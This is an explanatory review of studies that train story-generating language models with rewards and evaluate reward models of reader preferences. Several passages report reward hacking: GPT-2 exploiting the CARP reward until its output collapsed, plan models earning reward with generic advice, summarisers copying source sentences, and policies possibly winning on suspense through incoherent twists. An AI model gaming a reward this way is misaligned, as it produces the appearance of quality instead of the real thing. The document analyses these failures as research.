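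The researchers recruited 175 Mechanical Turk workers and kept answers from 150. Each worker read one plot from each source and rated it on Purdy and colleagues' seven statements and two new ones: that the story follows a single plot and that it resembles a soap opera. The trained model's plots scored significantly higher than the starting model's on plausible order and on following a single plot. They also scored higher on whether sentences make sense in context, but not significantly. The other six ratings, including quality and enjoyment, didn't differ significantly.

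Training on a reward calculated from verb positions, without human ratings, improved readers' judgements of event order. Tambwekar and colleagues also count it as a success that no rating fell significantly, because training on a reward can easily damage qualities the reward doesn't measure. But five plots per model are too few to rule out such damage or to be confident that the gains would hold for other plots, and the researchers warn that five random plots may not be representative. They also showed readers only plots of five to ten events, to make sure that the trained model's plots had reached their goal, so the test gives little information about the model's failures.

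Human translators had written the sentences, so ratings of the statements about interesting language and repetition mostly reflected their work and couldn't show much about the model. Grammar was somewhat worse than in the film summaries, because both models left slots empty more often and a verb such as "rob" is hard to use without an object.

### The same reward on a model that writes sentences

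GPT-2 writes whole sentences, so it needs no translators. *Goal-Directed Story Generation* (Alabdulkarim, Li and colleagues, 2021) applied nearly the same reward to a small GPT-2 already fine-tuned on science fiction plots. A program can replace one verb with another in an event, but doing this in a finished sentence often produces nonsense. So the researchers had GPT-2 write 20 candidate sentences at a time and looked for ones with verbs in a suitable group. A sentence got the full reward if its verb was in the current group or the next one toward the goal, a smaller reward if it skipped ahead, and none if its verb was in a group farther from the goal. The researchers trained GPT-2 on these rewards using PPO with a KL penalty.

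They also built a second system that left GPT-2 unchanged. GPT-2 wrote 25 possible next sentences, and a separate, much smaller network picked one. This network estimated how much reward each choice would lead to, using a list of facts extracted from the story so far, such as who is related to whom. The method is related to best-of-n selection, but it chooses after every sentence and takes future rewards into account.

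For the admire goal, the original GPT-2 reached the ending in 17% of stories, the fine-tuned one in 42% and the selector in 92%. For a second goal, discovering something, the figures were 19%, 33% and 98%.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues then recruited 64 people to compare pairs of stories with the same opening sentence. In the text, they describe a sample of 80 openings, but in the note under their results they mention only eight. Each cell below gives the percentages of wins and losses against the original GPT-2, which don't add up to 100 because the judges could also call a pair equal.

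| Property | Fine-tuned, admire | Fine-tuned, discover | Selector, admire | Selector, discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grammar | 6 / 39 | 16 / 52 | 58 / 13 | 72 / 9 |
| Avoids repetition | 35 / 19 | 63 / 26 | 29 / 26 | 34 / 9 |
| Plausible order | 19 / 32 | 23 / 48 | 61 / 19 | 45 / 23 |
| Sentences make sense in context | 16 / 39 | 16 / 55 | 61 / 19 | 50 / 13 |

Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the reward made it reach the goal more often and repeat itself less, but readers thought the order of events had become worse. Tambwekar and colleagues found the opposite with a very similar reward. GPT-2's perplexity on held-out text hardly changed (from 39.4 to 40.0 for admire), so it did not reveal that readers would find the stories worse. When the researchers combined the selector with the fine-tuned GPT-2, the stories reached the goal slightly more often than with the selector alone, but judges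 preferred them less often on grammar, order and local fit. The damage seems to come from changing the writing model, while the reward can be useful for choosing among sentences that the model already writes well.

The selector's advantage may be overstated, though. Its successful stories averaged fewer than five sentences, compared with about 15 for the original GPT-2, and a short story has fewer chances to go wrong. The judges also saw only stories from openings where every system except the original GPT-2 had reached the goal. Alabdulkarim and colleagues mark every result as significant, but this can't be right, because the results include an exact tie between two selectors and a 29% to 26% split that amounts to a difference of about one judge.

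### Scoring a plan by the story it helps to predict

Rewards based on verbs favour plots that move steadily towards their ending, which leaves little room for flashbacks. *Narrative Order Aware Story Generation via Bidirectional Pretraining Model with Optimal Transport* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes BPOT, a system designed to write stories with flashbacks that still make sense. One model plans the events and another turns the plan into a story. Between each pair of events, the plan has a label for whether the first happens before or after the second. If the police are hunting a thief and the next label is "after", the following sentence should describe something earlier, such as the theft.

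The reward depends on how well the plan helps the second model predict a story written by a person. For every sentence j of that story, the program calculates a loss L(j), which is high when the model gave the sentence a low probability. One event can affect several sentences, so Lu and colleagues use optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to match two distributions, to divide each event's influence among the sentences. Matching an event to a sentence costs little if their meanings are similar. Event i then receives the reward

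R(i) = −Σ T(i, j) · L(j),

where T(i, j) is the share that connects event i to sentence j. If an event has a share of 0.15 in a sentence with a loss of 10 and 0.05 in one with a loss of 20, its reward is −2.5. An event that makes those sentences easier to predict gets a reward closer to zero.

This formula does not check the order of events. BPOT learns about order from the labels and from an earlier training stage, in which the planning model fills in missing events and labels. To test how much the reward adds by itself, Lu and colleagues used 100 prompts, each calling for a five-sentence story with at least one flashback, and had five people judge every story.

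| System | Order matches the labels | Coherence (1 to 5) | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and writing models only | 90.0% | 2.40 | 3.56 |
| With the reward | 91.5% | 3.43 | 2.59 |
| With the reward and training on order (BPOT) | 95.8% | 4.11 | 1.82 |
| ChatGPT | 74.5% | 4.40 | 1.53 |

The reward raised coherence by a full point but had little effect on whether events came in the requested order, which improved mostly when the researchers added the earlier training stage. Readers ranked stories from the 2023 version of ChatGPT highest and found them the most coherent, even though it followed only 16% of the "after" labels, compared with 88% for BPOT. In these very short stories, a missing flashback evidently didn't bother readers much.

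### Making the real next chapter more probable

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, applied a similar idea to chapters of novels, using Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter language model. One copy of the model receives a summary of the book so far, descriptions of its main characters, the previous chapter, an outline of the whole story and a short synopsis of the next chapter. It reasons about these and writes a more detailed plan. A second copy, which is not trained, uses the plan to write the chapter.

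During training, the second copy doesn't have to write anything. The program measures its perplexity on the chapter that the novelist actually wrote, first without the plan and then with it. The improvement is

I = [1 − (perplexity with the plan) / (perplexity without it)] × 100.

If a plan lowers perplexity from 20 to 19.6, the improvement is 2%. Perplexity is a per-token average, so this makes a chapter of 2,500 tokens about 10²² times more probable. A plan's reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 for 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 for 1% to 2%, and 1 for anything higher. The researchers trained the planning copy using GRPO on 1,004 chapters from 22 books, with 16 plans per prompt and almost no KL penalty. Before training, the model's plans made the real chapters slightly less probable on average.

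People who work in creative writing then compared chapters of about 1,500 words for four other books, making 20 judgements for each pair of systems. The numbers of wins, losses and ties below are calculated from the percentages Gurung and Lapata published with and without ties.

| Property | Trained plan against no plan | Trained plan against untrained plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plot | 9–8–3 | 10–6–4 |
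| Characters | 7–8–5 | 8–5–7 |
| Creativity | 13–3–4 | 12–5–3 |
| Development | 9–8–3 | 10–5–5 |
| Language | 12–3–5 | 10–7–3 |
| Overall | 13–4–3 | 11–6–3 |

Readers preferred the trained system overall, and its clearest wins against chapters without a plan were in creativity and language. Its results for plot were close to even, which is surprising because the method trains plans. The right-hand column is the better test of the reward because both systems write a plan, but only one had the training. The trained system won on every property there, but 11 wins to 6 could easily happen by chance, and so could each of the other results in that column. When Gurung and Lapata had three people judge the same pairs, the raters agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.06 for language to 0.22 for creativity.

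Across 60 comparisons, readers tended to prefer chapters whose plans had received a higher reward, meaning that the plans had made the real chapter more probable. The correlation was 0.33, so the reward explains only about a tenth of the variation in readers' choices.

The effect also differed by genre. The next table gives the average improvement I for each kind of plan and the overall preferences, again as wins, losses and ties. A book can belong to two genres.

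| Genre | I, untrained plan | I, trained plan | Trained plan against no plan | Trained plan against untrained plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.68% | 1.68% | 5–0–0 | 3–1–1 |
| Fantasy | 0.50% | 1.11% | 4–4–2 | 6–4–0 |
| Romance | 0.27% | 0.91% | 2–2–1 | 3–2–0 |
| Historical | −0.33% | 0.60% | 6–2–2 | 5–3–2 |

Science fiction did best on both the reward and the ratings, but all five of its judgements concern one novel. When that novel is excluded, the trained system won 8 comparisons and lost 4 against chapters written without a plan. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters gained less from the same training, winning 9 comparisons and losing 8 against chapters written without a plan.

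Gurung and Lapata also fine-tuned a model directly on the novelists' chapters, and readers liked its repetitive output least. Rewarding plans for their effect on a chapter's probability worked much better than training the model to copy the chapters, at least with so few books. But the synopsis gives the model a rough outline of what happens next, so the experiment tests how well the model develops a given plot more than whether it can invent one. Readers in early trials almost always preferred the real chapters to the generated ones.

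### What happened to variety

Tambwekar and colleagues' training reduces variety by design. It pushes plots through the same sequence of verb groups, and over 93% of them end with the same class of verb. They didn't measure how much the plots otherwise differed. Alabdulkarim and colleagues measured the share of stories that repeat a four-word sequence. For the admire goal, this share fell from 36% to 3% when they fine-tuned GPT-2, but the stories were also shorter, and the measure can't detect when two stories share a plot.

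Lu and colleagues come closer to measuring diversity across prompts. When they added the reward, the ratio of distinct four-word sequences to the total rose from 62.6% to 65.1% for the short stories. On a second set of stories, about 250 tokens long, it rose from 57.9% to 60.2% with little change in length. So the reward didn't make the wording more uniform, though the plots could still have become more alike.

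For chapters, Gurung and Lapata measured only the variety of words within each one, which barely changed. In the plans and the reasoning behind them, the share of three-word sequences that didn't appear in the model's input fell from 61% before training to 30% after, because the model had learned to copy much more from that input.

A follow-up study found a further problem with these plans. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, report that the original reward led the model to repeat generic advice, such as that the chapter should be interesting. They call this a form of mode collapse. Such advice can earn a reward because it makes almost any chapter slightly more probable. They therefore changed the reward to

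I(real next chapter) − γ · I(random chapter from another book),

where γ sets the weight of the second term. If γ is 1, advice that improves both chapters by 1% earns nothing, while a plan that improves the right chapter by 1.5% and the wrong one by 0.1% earns 1.4. With the new reward, the number of different words in the plans divided by the total number rose from 0.046 to 0.136. Plans are only about 100 tokens long, so ratios this low must come from pooling many plans, and the rise means that plans for different chapters had less wording in common. In a new round of human comparisons, readers preferred chapters from the model trained on this reward to those from the untrained model, but the comparisons didn't include the original reward. The word counts also cover only the plans, and say nothing about how much several chapters written for the same prompt would differ.

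## Training stories on people's own preferences

Nobody has written a program that recognises suspense or a satisfying ending, so to train a model for qualities like these, researchers collect readers' judgements of stories and fit a reward model to them. Three of the four experiments below date from 2019 to 2023 and used models much weaker than today's, so their stories are of little interest now. But their designs show how much a test of this kind of training can miss.

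### Happier and more vivid continuations

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from unpublished books by adding another 24 tokens. Labellers compared four continuations on a single quality rather than on how well they were written. In one version of the task, they picked the most "positive and happy" continuation, considering the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events. In the other, they picked the most vividly descriptive one, counting only physical details.

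A model trained on 5,000 of these choices did almost as well as one trained on 20,000, and results got worse only with fewer than 5,000. When labellers compared the two models on 1,024 excerpts, they preferred the 5,000-choice model's continuations 48% of the time for positive mood and 47% for description. People also preferred the 5,000-choice model to the model trained on Amazon reviews in 77% of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needs so little data because language models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples. If so, 5,000 is a poor guide to how many labels a reward model would need to recognise a good plot.

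During training, the researchers adjusted the weight of the KL penalty to reach a chosen distance from the starting model. For positive mood they chose a KL divergence of 10, so a typical continuation became about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) more probable, or about 1.5 times per token. In a test with the review classifier as the reward, letting the model move further raised the reward but made the text less natural.

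One of their published examples also hints at a loss of variety. In the story's opening, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The untuned model wrote three continuations, in which a visitor introduces herself, someone asks to speak to an officer, and someone offers help. A policeman smiles in all three of the trained model's continuations. A labeller looking for a happy continuation could reasonably choose any of them. A single example can't show how often this happened.

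In the same study, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to summaries, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. The researchers suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate. Labellers have even more reason to look for shortcuts when they judge long stories.

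### Learning from written critiques

Writers who share drafts online often comment on each other's work, and these comments contain far more detail than a choice between two texts. For *Cut the CARP*, Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021) collected about 1.38 million comments on particular passages from more than 80,000 stories. They used these comments to build a model that judges how well a comment fits a passage.

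CARP consists of two neural networks. One turns a passage into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a comment. They are trained by contrastive learning. Each training step processes 2,048 passages with their comments, then adjusts the networks to make each passage's list more similar to that of its own comment and less similar to those of the other 2,047. The networks could learn to match passages with comments just by shared names or quotations, so the researchers replaced the names and masked any quotation of four words or more. After training, anyone can write a new comment, such as "Could use more visual imagery", and CARP will score how well it fits a passage.

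A high score means that the passage resembles others that drew comments similar to the one it is paired with. The score doesn't quite measure a preference, because the commenters never compared two versions of a passage. Matiana and colleagues tested the scores by asking 200 people which of nine comments fitted each story. CARP's scores were closer to people's choices than a much larger language model's scores were, but the test covered only seven stories.

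A year later, Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues used CARP as a reward in *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on five-sentence stories about everyday events. Then they trained it with PPO to write continuations of up to 60 tokens that fitted a chosen description, such as having a lot of imagery.

The results were unreliable. For some descriptions GPT-2 learned nothing, and for others it exploited the reward and its output collapsed. Castricato and colleagues explain that CARP gave many continuations similar, middling scores. If one continuation scores 0.31 and another 0.33, PPO gets little signal about which to encourage, so how well training worked depended on how sensitive CARP happened to be to the description.

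Their remedy was to replace free descriptions with a small set of categories:

1. They grouped the comments by similarity, which produced 91 clusters and left about half of the comments unassigned.
2. They read samples from each cluster, named its subject, merged duplicates and dropped unclear ones.
3. They chose six well-separated subjects: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting.
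4. Using 1,000 examples of each, they trained CARP to divide 100% of probability among the six. In place of a written description, each category has a set of numbers that training adjusts, a technique called prompt tuning.

A passage now gets a high reward for imagery only if it fits imagery better than the other five subjects, which separates good continuations from middling ones more clearly. The researchers also made a version for whether the main character is good, neutral or evil. GPT-J, a language model, supplied the training labels for that version instead of people.

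To test the stories, 25 people each read 44 passages and picked the category they thought each one was meant to fit. The table gives the share of correct answers. GeDi uses a second model to steer GPT-2's word choices, and GPT-NeoX, a model over 20 times larger, received the category in its prompt.

| Category | GeDi | GPT-NeoX | Plain CARP reward | CARP with categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (six options) | 37.1% | 48.9% | 53.3% | 61.5% |
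| Character's morality (three options) | 56.1% | 46.0% | 50.6% | 67.5% |

The remedy scored highest on both subject and morality. But if the passages were spread evenly, each system had only about 180 readings for subject, so the 8-point gap there between the two CARP rewards could be due to chance. The 17-point gap for morality is more convincing. Castricato and colleagues call their results an upper bound of sorts, because they picked subjects that were easy to tell apart.

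The paper describes these figures as preferences, but readers only had to recognise the category. One passage trained for imagery describes a monster whose glow turns everything to "a damnable criseness". Readers can easily identify this as imagery even though "criseness" isn't a word, so the passage would pass the test however little sense it made. CARP also can't assess longer structure, since it learned from comments on short passages.

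### Five questions about a plot

Zhu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Story Plot Generator*, came closer to what readers want from a whole story. They worked with plots of about 1,000 tokens, each with a setting, several characters and a two-level outline. An earlier system needed over a hundred calls to a language model to write one plot. They rebuilt it with Llama 2, an open model, generated 12,824 usable plots, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on them to write a whole plot in a single call. This supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model was the starting point for preference training.

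For the training signal, they generated 7,000 pairs of plots, with the same premise for both plots in a pair. People answered five questions about each pair:

- interest: which plot is more interesting overall
- book or film: which would make the more interesting book or movie
- suspense: which creates more suspense and surprise
- characters: which has characters or events the reader cares about more
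- ending: which has the better ending

They also had to explain their first answer in at least 25 words, which made it harder to answer carelessly. None of the questions is about whether the plot makes sense or its events come in a plausible order.

Readers answered "both" or "neither" for between a quarter and a third of the pairs. Zhu and colleagues left these answers out when they trained the reward models, which is common but discards information. Readers answered "neither" to 24% of the questions about endings, so the reward model for endings never learned from those disappointing pairs.

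On every question, readers also chose the second plot more often than the first, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The order probably influenced some readers, unless the two positions held different kinds of plot. Always choosing the second plot would match about 57% of the remaining answers on four of the questions and 55% on endings. The reward models matched between 59% and 67%, so they were far from reliable.

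Zhu and colleagues trained a separate reward model and policy for each question, using the reward model to train the policy. Training lasted only 20 steps of 64 plots, or 40 steps for endings. They then had the trained policy and the starting model each write plots for 300 premises per question, and asked GPT-4 which plot for each premise was better on the quality that question was about.

| Trained and judged on | Reward-model accuracy | Trained policy wins | Starting model wins | Ties | Difference (points) |
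|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 60.5% | 54.0% | 44.0% | 2.0% | +10.0 |
| Book or film | 59.0% | 46.0% | 50.3% | 3.7% | −4.3 |
| Suspense | 63.7% | 60.0% | 39.3% | 0.7% | +20.7 |
| Characters | 59.5% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 2.0% | +2.0 |
| Ending | 67.2% | 53.7% | 42.3% | 4.0% | +11.3 |

With 300 pairs, the 95% margin on the difference is about 11 points. It comes from

1.96 × √[(w + l − (w − l)²) / n],

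where w and l are the shares of wins and losses and n is the number of pairs. For suspense, w is 0.600 and l is 0.393, which gives a margin of 11.0 points.

Only the gain in suspense clearly exceeds the margin of error. The gain for endings barely exceeds it, and if training had no effect, there would be a 23% chance of at least one of five results exceeding it. The results for interest, characters, and book or film are compatible with no change.

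A loss of 4.3 points isn't good evidence that the book-or-film policy got worse, though Zhu and colleagues suggest that it did because its reward model was the least accurate. Even the difference between it and the policy trained for interest, which was trained on a very similar question, is 14.3 points, with a margin of error of about 16. The reward model for endings was the most accurate, but it produced only about half the gain of the one for suspense, despite twice as much training.

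OpenAssistant's 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA wrote the 7,000 labelled pairs. The accuracy figures come from held-out pairs of the same kind, so the reward models may have been less accurate on the plots written during training by a different model, Llama 2.

### What GPT-4's verdicts are worth

The margin accounts only for chance differences between premises, not for the possibility that GPT-4 judges plots differently from human readers. Zhu and colleagues took some precautions, such as shuffling the order of the plots and telling GPT-4 to ignore their length.

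In one published example, GPT-4 compares two mysteries on suspense. It picks the one in which the chief suspect, a former housekeeper, turns out to be a ghost and to have an accomplice in the murder. GPT-4's explanation lists these twists as strengths but doesn't address whether they fit together. If a policy can win on suspense by adding twists, its stories may become less coherent, and none of the five questions measures coherence.

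*Learning Personalized Alignment in Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) tests how often GPT-4 picks the same plot as an individual reader, using labels that Zhu and colleagues collected from 403 people. GPT-4 agreed with the reader 50.2% of the time on interest, 49.6% on book or film, 50.6% on characters, 54.3% on endings and 59.6% on suspense. Chance agreement is 50%, and each figure is based on roughly 160 to 230 pairs, so GPT-4 clearly did better than chance only on suspense.

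The comparison isn't exact, because this test also gave GPT-4 one earlier judgement by the same reader from which to infer that person's taste, and this may have made its answers better or worse. Readers also disagree with each other, so no judge could match all of them. Still, GPT-4's verdicts on interest and characters seem to be almost no help in predicting what a given reader would choose.

Even the result for suspense looks much smaller in terms of readers' choices. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's plot in 60.4% of pairs. If a reader agrees with GPT-4 59.6% of the time whichever plot it picks, the share of pairs in which the reader prefers the trained policy's plot is

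0.604 × 0.596 + 0.396 × 0.404 ≈ 0.52.

Agreement may have been higher on these pairs than on the labelled ones, particularly if training made some plots much more suspenseful. But a 60% win rate with GPT-4 is possible even if readers hardly notice a difference.

### A recent experiment with human judges

*Rewarding Creativity*, a 2026 study by researchers at Alibaba, used people for the final judgements. The model it trained has 72 billion parameters and continues a story from an outline, character profiles and the plot so far. The researchers fine-tuned it on excerpts of up to 2,000 characters from published novels, then trained it with GRPO.

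Professional screenwriters labeled more than 4,000 pairs of stories. The researchers added pairs for which several language models all chose the same story regardless of which one came first. An appendix describes the preference data as machine annotations, so it's hard to tell how much of the training signal came from people. The reward model writes an analysis of both stories before it chooses one, rather than only outputting a number.

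On 300 new prompts, human judges preferred the trained policy to its SFT starting point in 72.4% of comparisons and preferred the starting point in 17.5%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading commercial model in 2025, the policy won 59.1% and lost 25.4%. These gaps are several times larger than the margin of error for 300 comparisons.

The study also provides better evidence than Zhu and colleagues did that the reward model's accuracy matters. The researchers repeated the training with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, changing nothing else. This model agreed with screenwriters on 54.1% of test pairs, compared with 68.3% for the one that writes an analysis. Judges preferred the stories from the policy trained with the more accurate reward model in 62.7% of comparisons. *StoryAlign* (2026) finds that current reward models still capture people's story preferences poorly.

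Judges gave these overall preferences one pair at a time, so they could have preferred the trained policy's stories even if those stories had become more engaging but slightly less coherent, or more alike. The researchers also collected separate ratings of coherence, creativity and engagement on a 12-point scale, but their main results give only the overall wins and losses.

### A test that could detect trade-offs

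Zhu and colleagues trained five policies, each for a different question, and judged each policy only on its own question. Judging each one on the other four questions as well could have shown whether training for one quality damages another. The table below shows their results as differences in percentage points from the starting model, with a question mark for each combination they didn't test.

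| Policy trained for | Interest | Book or film | Suspense | Characters | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | +10.0 | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Book or film | ? | −4.3 | ? | ? | ? |
| Suspense | ? | ? | +20.7 | ? | ? |
| Characters | ? | ? | ? | +2.0 | ? |
| Ending | ? | ? | ? | ? | +11.3 |

A trade-off would appear as a negative number off the diagonal. For example, −15 in the suspense row under characters would mean that training for suspense had made readers care less about the characters. Developers might then try a reward that combines both qualities. If every number in the suspense row were instead about +20, the reward model for suspense would probably have learned to recognise plots that readers like in general.

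Filling in the table wouldn't require any more training. Readers could answer all five questions about the same 300 pairs of plots per policy, or 1,500 pairs in total. Reading two plots takes about six minutes at 250 words a minute, so one reader per pair would need 150 hours in total. But a reader who answers all five questions may let a general impression decide every answer, as Chhun and colleagues' raters seem to have done, and this would hide trade-offs. Using a different reader for each question would avoid the problem but raise the total to 750 hours.

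Three hundred pairs would still be too few to detect small losses. To reduce the margin of error from 11 points to 5, the researchers would need about 1,500 pairs for each policy. They would also have to correct for the number of comparisons, because with 20 untested cells, about one would appear significant at the 95% level by chance even if there were no trade-offs.

The policies would also have to be comparable. The policy for endings was trained for twice as many steps as the others, so any extra damage in its row might come from the longer training. Stopping every policy at the same KL divergence from the starting model would make the comparison fairer. A sixth policy, trained with a reward model that learned from randomly shuffled labels, would show what this kind of training does to plots when the reward carries no information about quality.

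The table also needs more columns, most obviously for coherence and event order, because a policy could easily gain suspense by adding twists that don't fit. Measuring variety, both for one prompt and across prompts, requires separate samples of plots. Without them, a policy could win on suspense by putting a secret accomplice in every plot, and nobody would notice the repetition.

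## How well reward models predict which story readers prefer

Zhu and colleagues' reward models matched readers' choices 59% to 67% of the time. Researchers train newer reward models on tens of thousands of story pairs and test them on sets of stories where the preferred one is already known. The scores have improved, but they depend heavily on how the researchers decided which story was preferred.

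### Reddit votes as labels

On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum, one user posts a prompt, others reply with stories, and readers vote for the stories they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses these votes to create 43,827 pairs of stories for training reward models and 2,480 for testing them. The test stories average 550 words.

Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes, as well as pairs in which the winner's lead was less than 25% of its own votes. They also kept a pair only if the winner was posted later, because an earlier story's lead might come from having more time to collect votes. When they trained a small reward model without this timing rule, its accuracy levelled off at 65%, even though it had many more pairs to learn from.

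Votes still measure more than quality. Fein and colleagues mention that humour, the time of posting, the author's reputation and the forum's social dynamics also affect them. To find out which features attract votes, they fitted a simple model to interpretable features, and it correctly predicted the preferred story in 61.2% of held-out pairs. Sustained first-person narration had the largest weight and counted against a story, while characters' inner thoughts and witty dialogue counted in its favour. They also read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or a clever joke. For example, in one 50-word winner, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens her microphone, pours out shampoo and washes her hair.

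Most of the losing stories were grammatical and coherent. A reward model trained on these pairs therefore has many examples for learning to recognise a good twist, but few for learning to recognise a plot that makes no sense. If a policy's stories became less coherent during training, it might not lower their scores.

Fein and colleagues tested ten language models, all now old, as judges without training them for the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at 73%, several others scored 70% or 71%, and the smallest open models scored about 60%. Two kinds of reward model trained on LitBench reached 78%, one of them a Bradley-Terry model built on Llama with 8 billion parameters. The margin of error is about 2 points, so their lead over Claude is probably real, but the trained models had learned this forum's tastes from its older stories.

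People wrote all the LitBench stories, but a reward model used in training has to score stories written by a language model. Fein and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on such stories by having it rank 64 stories that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote for each of 40 prompts. Then 46 online workers compared the top story with the bottom one, with 10 to 13 workers per pair, and chose the top story 56.4% of the time. This is a small advantage for the story ranked first of 64 over the one ranked last, and with so few prompts and workers, the true figure could be close to 50%. The same reward model also did poorly on four of five other collections of writing preferences, many of them about machine-written text or edits to it. Its accuracy was between 47% and 54% on those four and 67% on the fifth.

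### Labels that rest on assumptions

*StoryAlign*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, introduced a harder test called StoryRMB. Each of its 1,133 items has one preferred story and three rejected ones for the same prompt, and the stories average about 3,000 words.

In 509 items, the preferred story is by a person and the other three are by language models. The researchers assumed that the human story was best and asked annotators to confirm it. They started with 600 items and dropped the 91 that annotators marked "unsure", which left no items where an annotator thought a model's story was better. The way they asked may have encouraged annotators to say yes.

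Language models wrote all four stories in the other 624 items, and four more language models scored them. When those scores produced very different rankings, which happened for 230 items, people ranked the stories. For the remaining 394, people checked the ranking based on the models' average scores and kept it if they couldn't decide. So people ranked the stories without a proposed ranking in only about a fifth of the benchmark.

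In the main results, the best existing model was GPT-4o, which picked the preferred story 66.3% of the time. Several widely used reward models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, and one got only 14.9%. A score that far below chance means the model systematically favours some trait that is more common in the rejected stories. *StoryAlign* reports that existing reward models tend to score machine-written stories above human ones.

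An appendix reports that a published method for prompting a language model to rate stories picked the right story in 94% of the items with only machine-written stories and 54% of those with a human story. The average, weighted by the number of items, is about 76%, higher than GPT-4o's score. The 94% may be partly circular, since language models' scores helped to produce the labels for the machine-only items.

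The researchers also trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on roughly 100,000 pairs from four sources.

| Pairs | Preferred story | Rejected story | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | Human story with more readers | Similar human story with fewer readers | Readers' behaviour |
| 30,000 | Human story | A model's rewrite of it | Assumption that the human version is better |
| 10,000 | Model's story, written with access to a human one | Model's story, written without it | Assumption that the human example helps |
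| About 50,000 | Story that a language model judged better, or that a larger model wrote | Story by the same or a smaller model | A model's verdict, or an assumption about size |

The labels on about 40,000 pairs therefore assume that human or human-guided text is better, and the researchers checked each version of this assumption on just 20 pairs. Even if all 20 checks succeeded, as many as 14% of the labels could be wrong. Most of the rewrites were supposed to make the story worse, for example by giving it an ending that doesn't fit. But some of the published instructions ask for a more poetic version or more of the characters' inner conflicts, and the result is still labeled the worse story.

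The researchers made the 10,000 guided pairs because their first approach failed. They had used the human stories themselves as the preferred ones, and the reward model scored below 30% on StoryRMB. They suspect that it had learned to recognise superficial differences between human and machine text instead of quality.

The better of two StoryReward versions scored 75.0%. When the researchers replaced the 6,000 pairs based on reader numbers with machine-written ones, the reported overall score fell only to 73.9%, which is within the margin of error. The replaced pairs were the only ones labelled according to readers' behaviour, and reader numbers measure what people opened more than what they liked.

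StoryReward was also better than other reward models at best-of-n selection. Llama 3.1 wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, people ranked them, and each reward model picked one story per prompt. StoryReward picked the lower-ranked story in fewer than 30% of its comparisons with each of the other models. These comparisons don't show how much a user gains from having 16 stories to choose from, because they didn't include a randomly chosen story as a baseline.

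### Writing an analysis before the verdict

*Rewarding Creativity* uses a generative reward model, which gives its verdict in words. The model reads two continuations of the same story, along with the outline and character profiles. Before choosing one, it writes an analysis of their coherence, originality and emotional effect, and of how well they follow the outline.

The screenwriters who labelled the training pairs recorded only their choices, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the analyses. They gave it each pair twice, reversing the order of the stories, and kept its analysis only if it chose the screenwriter's favourite both times. About 1,400 of more than 4,000 pairs passed, or roughly a third, compared with the quarter that would have passed by random guessing. The reward model learned to imitate these analyses through supervised fine-tuning.

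The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on the remaining pairs and on others that several language models had labelled unanimously. The reward was +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They multiplied it by 1.5 for confident mistakes and low-confidence correct answers, and by 0.5 for confident correct answers, so that the model would learn less from pairs it already judged well.

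This practice raised the largest version's agreement with screenwriters from 63.1% to 68.3% on 500 new pairs. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 62.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0%. The lead over Claude is only slightly larger than the margin of error. The Bradley-Terry model scored 54.1%, which could be no better than chance.

Fein and colleagues found the opposite. Their generative model scored 78% when it answered only A or B, and 72% when it wrote out its reasoning first. This is possibly because they only trained it to copy GPT-4.1's reasoning, while the other model was trained further with rewards for correct verdicts. The Bradley-Terry model on LitBench was also trained on about ten times as many human-labelled pairs.

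A third test, *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses 1,800 pairs of machine-written texts in English and Chinese, rated by trained annotators. The three generative reward models that reason before judging picked the preferred text about 65% of the time on average across both languages, and the weakest scored close to chance in Chinese. The paper reports 81.8% for this type of model, but that is the best one's score in English.

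### Chance and the ceiling

It's tempting to rank these results by percentage, but the tests differ in what chance would give and in how the labels were made.

| Test | Who or what decided the labels | Choice | Chance | Best untrained judge in main results | Best model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Reddit votes | One of two | 50% | 73% | 78% |
| StoryRMB | Annotators, who mostly checked a proposed answer | One of four | 25% | 66.3% | 75.0% |
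| *Rewarding Creativity* | Screenwriters | One of two | 50% | 62.0% | 68.3% |

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough way to convert between one choice in two and one in four. If a is the odds that a scorer ranks the preferred story above any single rejected one, its accuracy is

a / (a + 1) for two stories, and a / (a + 3) for four.

A scorer with 78% accuracy on pairs has odds of about 3.5 to 1, so it would pick the right story out of four about 54% of the time. StoryReward's 75.0% on sets of four corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, or 90% on pairs. This conversion corrects only for the number of stories, and StoryReward may also have had an easier task, because in many of its items the right answer is a human story and the other three are machine-written.

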